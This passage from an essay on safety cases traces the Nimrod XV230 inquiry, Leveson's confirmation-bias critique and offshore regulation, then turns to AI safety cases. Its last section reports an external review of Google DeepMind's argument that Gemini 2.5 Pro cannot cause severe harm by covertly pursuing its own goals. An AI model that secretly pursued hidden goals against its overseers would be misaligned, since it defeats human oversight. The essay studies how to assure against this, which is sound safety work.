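This stays above 5% until p reaches about 9.5%. A fleet could therefore have almost a one in ten chance of such an accident every year and still, with some luck, go thirty years without one. The Nimrod's risk also changed over time. The aircraft were ageing, the MOD kept postponing their retirement, and they flew more missions from the late 1990s.

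The belief was also convenient, because the part of the MOD that supported the aircraft was trying to cut its costs by 20% in five years, and a serious search for hazards might have found some that were expensive to fix. Haddon-Cave blamed these cuts and repeated reorganisations for distracting the MOD from safety. A better safety case might have saved XV230, as he believed, but the MOD would still have had to pay to fix the hazards that the safety case revealed.

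### What Haddon-Cave wanted to change

Haddon-Cave found similar problems in military safety cases generally. Consultants who had sometimes never seen the equipment wrote long documents in obscure language and gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones. Auditors checked whether people had followed the process, not whether the argument was sound. He called the result "paper safety". *DesCert* (2022), a work on designing systems for certification, says the Nimrod safety case drew attention away from the simple need to keep fuel and ignition apart.

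The railways had similar problems. After a train crash at Ladbroke Grove in London, a former railway inspector told Cullen that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. The yearly compliance checks in Anthropic's policy and in Illinois law have much the same limitation.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he considered invaluable when people used them properly. His main recommendations were:

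- Rename them "Risk Cases", so that authors would start by looking for risks instead of assuming safety.
- Have the regulator and the armed forces write them, not contractors.
- Give the people who fly and maintain the aircraft a major role.
- Keep them short, easy to understand and in proportion to the danger.
- Maintain one case throughout an aircraft's life, with a single register of its risks.

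He also proposed an independent authority for military aviation safety. In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013), he said the government had accepted almost all of his 84 recommendations, and he praised the Military Aviation Authority it had set up.

Feakins and colleagues report that the MOD considered the new name, "risk case", but rejected it. The Military Aviation Authority's manual, *MASSC*, still uses the term "safety case" but has a chapter on common mistakes, including those in the Nimrod case.

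Safety cases also proved difficult to shorten. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* notes that consultants' fees were more than £3 million for a second Nimrod safety case, compared with several hundred thousand pounds for the first. The MOD had good reason to pay for more analysis, since a second failure would have been very embarrassing, but higher spending on consultants was not the change Haddon-Cave intended.

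### Leveson's objection

Haddon-Cave thought people had used a good method badly, but Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the method itself encourages the mistake. Her paper *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, first circulated in 2011, is one of the best-known criticisms of safety cases. She worries about confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. An engineer whose job is to argue that an aircraft is safe will collect reasons to think so, and may overlook the fuel pipes next to the hot duct that someone looking for fire hazards might check first.

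The bias can also spread to the regulator, who may adopt the way of thinking in a safety argument instead of challenging it. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a post to an engineers' mailing list, Ladkin (2014) asked why the bias, if it was such a big problem, did not badly affect the engineers who certify civil aircraft. That example looks weaker after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The US regulator had let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work.

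A later post in the discussion, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, notes that some companies present the same evidence about the same equipment to regulators that require safety cases and to regulators that do not. The writer saw no systematic bias in how assessors treated this evidence. This is one engineer's experience, but it suggests that Leveson's problem may affect any system in which companies supply the evidence about their own products.

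Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases, reject some of the criticisms, such as the claim that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. But they accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk.

### A regulator that can refuse

The offshore rules give someone outside the company the power to act against the bias, though they do not remove it. An operator that cannot persuade the HSE cannot run its platform, so it has a strong reason to look for the weaknesses the HSE might find. The MOD, by contrast, was accepting a safety case for the Nimrod, an aircraft it wanted to keep using, and refusing would have caused the MOD problems.

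No fire or explosion on a British offshore platform since Piper Alpha has killed nearly as many people. This is encouraging, but disasters on that scale are rare, so the decades without one are open to the same objection as the Nimrod's thirty years. The industry also changed its equipment, training and management after 1988, so it is hard to say how much the safety cases contributed.

Buhl and colleagues found that most practitioners consider safety cases effective, but that there is little empirical research on whether they are. The practitioners' opinion is some evidence, although many of them earn a living from safety cases. Even offshore, some safety cases are more than 800 pages long, and people in the industry have questioned whether anyone benefits from documents of that length.

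How well the power to refuse works also depends on who holds it. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) cites the legal scholar Rena Steinzor's criticism that safety cases rely on the regulatory culture around them. A regulator that has too few experts, or is under political pressure to maintain oil production, could accept a weak case as QinetiQ did.

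### Safety cases for AI

Frontier developers have started to borrow the method. Feakins and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety frameworks. Anthropic's current policy recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that they have contained certain risks. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, made safety cases a research programme in 2024. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, its researchers Buhl, Hilton and colleagues present safety cases as a way for developers to carry out the plans in their frameworks.

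Buhl, Sett and colleagues say a safety case must justify the developer's framework as well as show that the developer followed it. For example, it could explain why a model below the developer's capability thresholds is safe enough to release. A developer that met this standard could not set a threshold too high and then simply point out that its model was below it.

Feakins and colleagues doubt that current work on AI safety cases will achieve this, and warn that it could lead to paper safety. They object that most of this work focuses on the decision to release a finished model. Aircraft engines are safe because engineers made careful choices throughout their development, not just because none failed in a test. They want an AI safety case to start before training and continue until the developer retires the model. It would cover choices such as which data on biological weapons to leave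 out of training. The developer would keep a log of hazards and name a person responsible for accepting the remaining risk.

The Nimrod case shows that logging a hazard does not ensure that anyone deals with it, since H73 was logged. Naming a person responsible for the hazard might help more, because nobody could then assume that someone else had dealt with it.

Outsourcing is less of a danger for AI developers, whose own experts usually write their safety arguments. Those experts understand the models but work for companies that want to release them. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) therefore want someone to argue against the safety case and search systematically for facts that would defeat it. One question on their checklist is whether the developer has looked for evidence against its own claim.

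Some researchers find that writing the argument helps them notice problems. Joshua Clymer, who co-wrote an early paper on safety cases, says in *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases?* that doing so improved his understanding of how to reduce AI risks. His example is a fault too rare to appear in tests that would appear once many people use the model. This is some evidence against Leveson's view, though Clymer was not trying to get a product released.

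In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), an outside team tried the adversarial approach on Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. DeepMind argued that to cause such harm, a model would need to be aware of its own situation and able to act covertly as well as the best humans. Tests indicated that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities.

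Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months. They found that it neither defined "severe harm" nor specified which Google teams would use the model. They also found little evidence for a key premise, that people under normal workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm.

As a counterexample, the reviewers cited the faulty CrowdStrike software update of July 2024, which involved no secrecy but disrupted 8.5 million computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. They also cited a 2012 trading error that cost Knight Capital more than $460 million. This example is less convincing because the loss was below the $1 billion they counted as severe.

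The reviewers praised Google DeepMind for publishing an unusually clear argument, which allowed them to find its flaws. But they had only limited contact with the company, whereas METR had worked inside Anthropic for weeks. The reviewers also could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case in deciding to deploy the model or had written it only as research. They recommended that reviewers ask at the start which decision a safety case is meant to inform.
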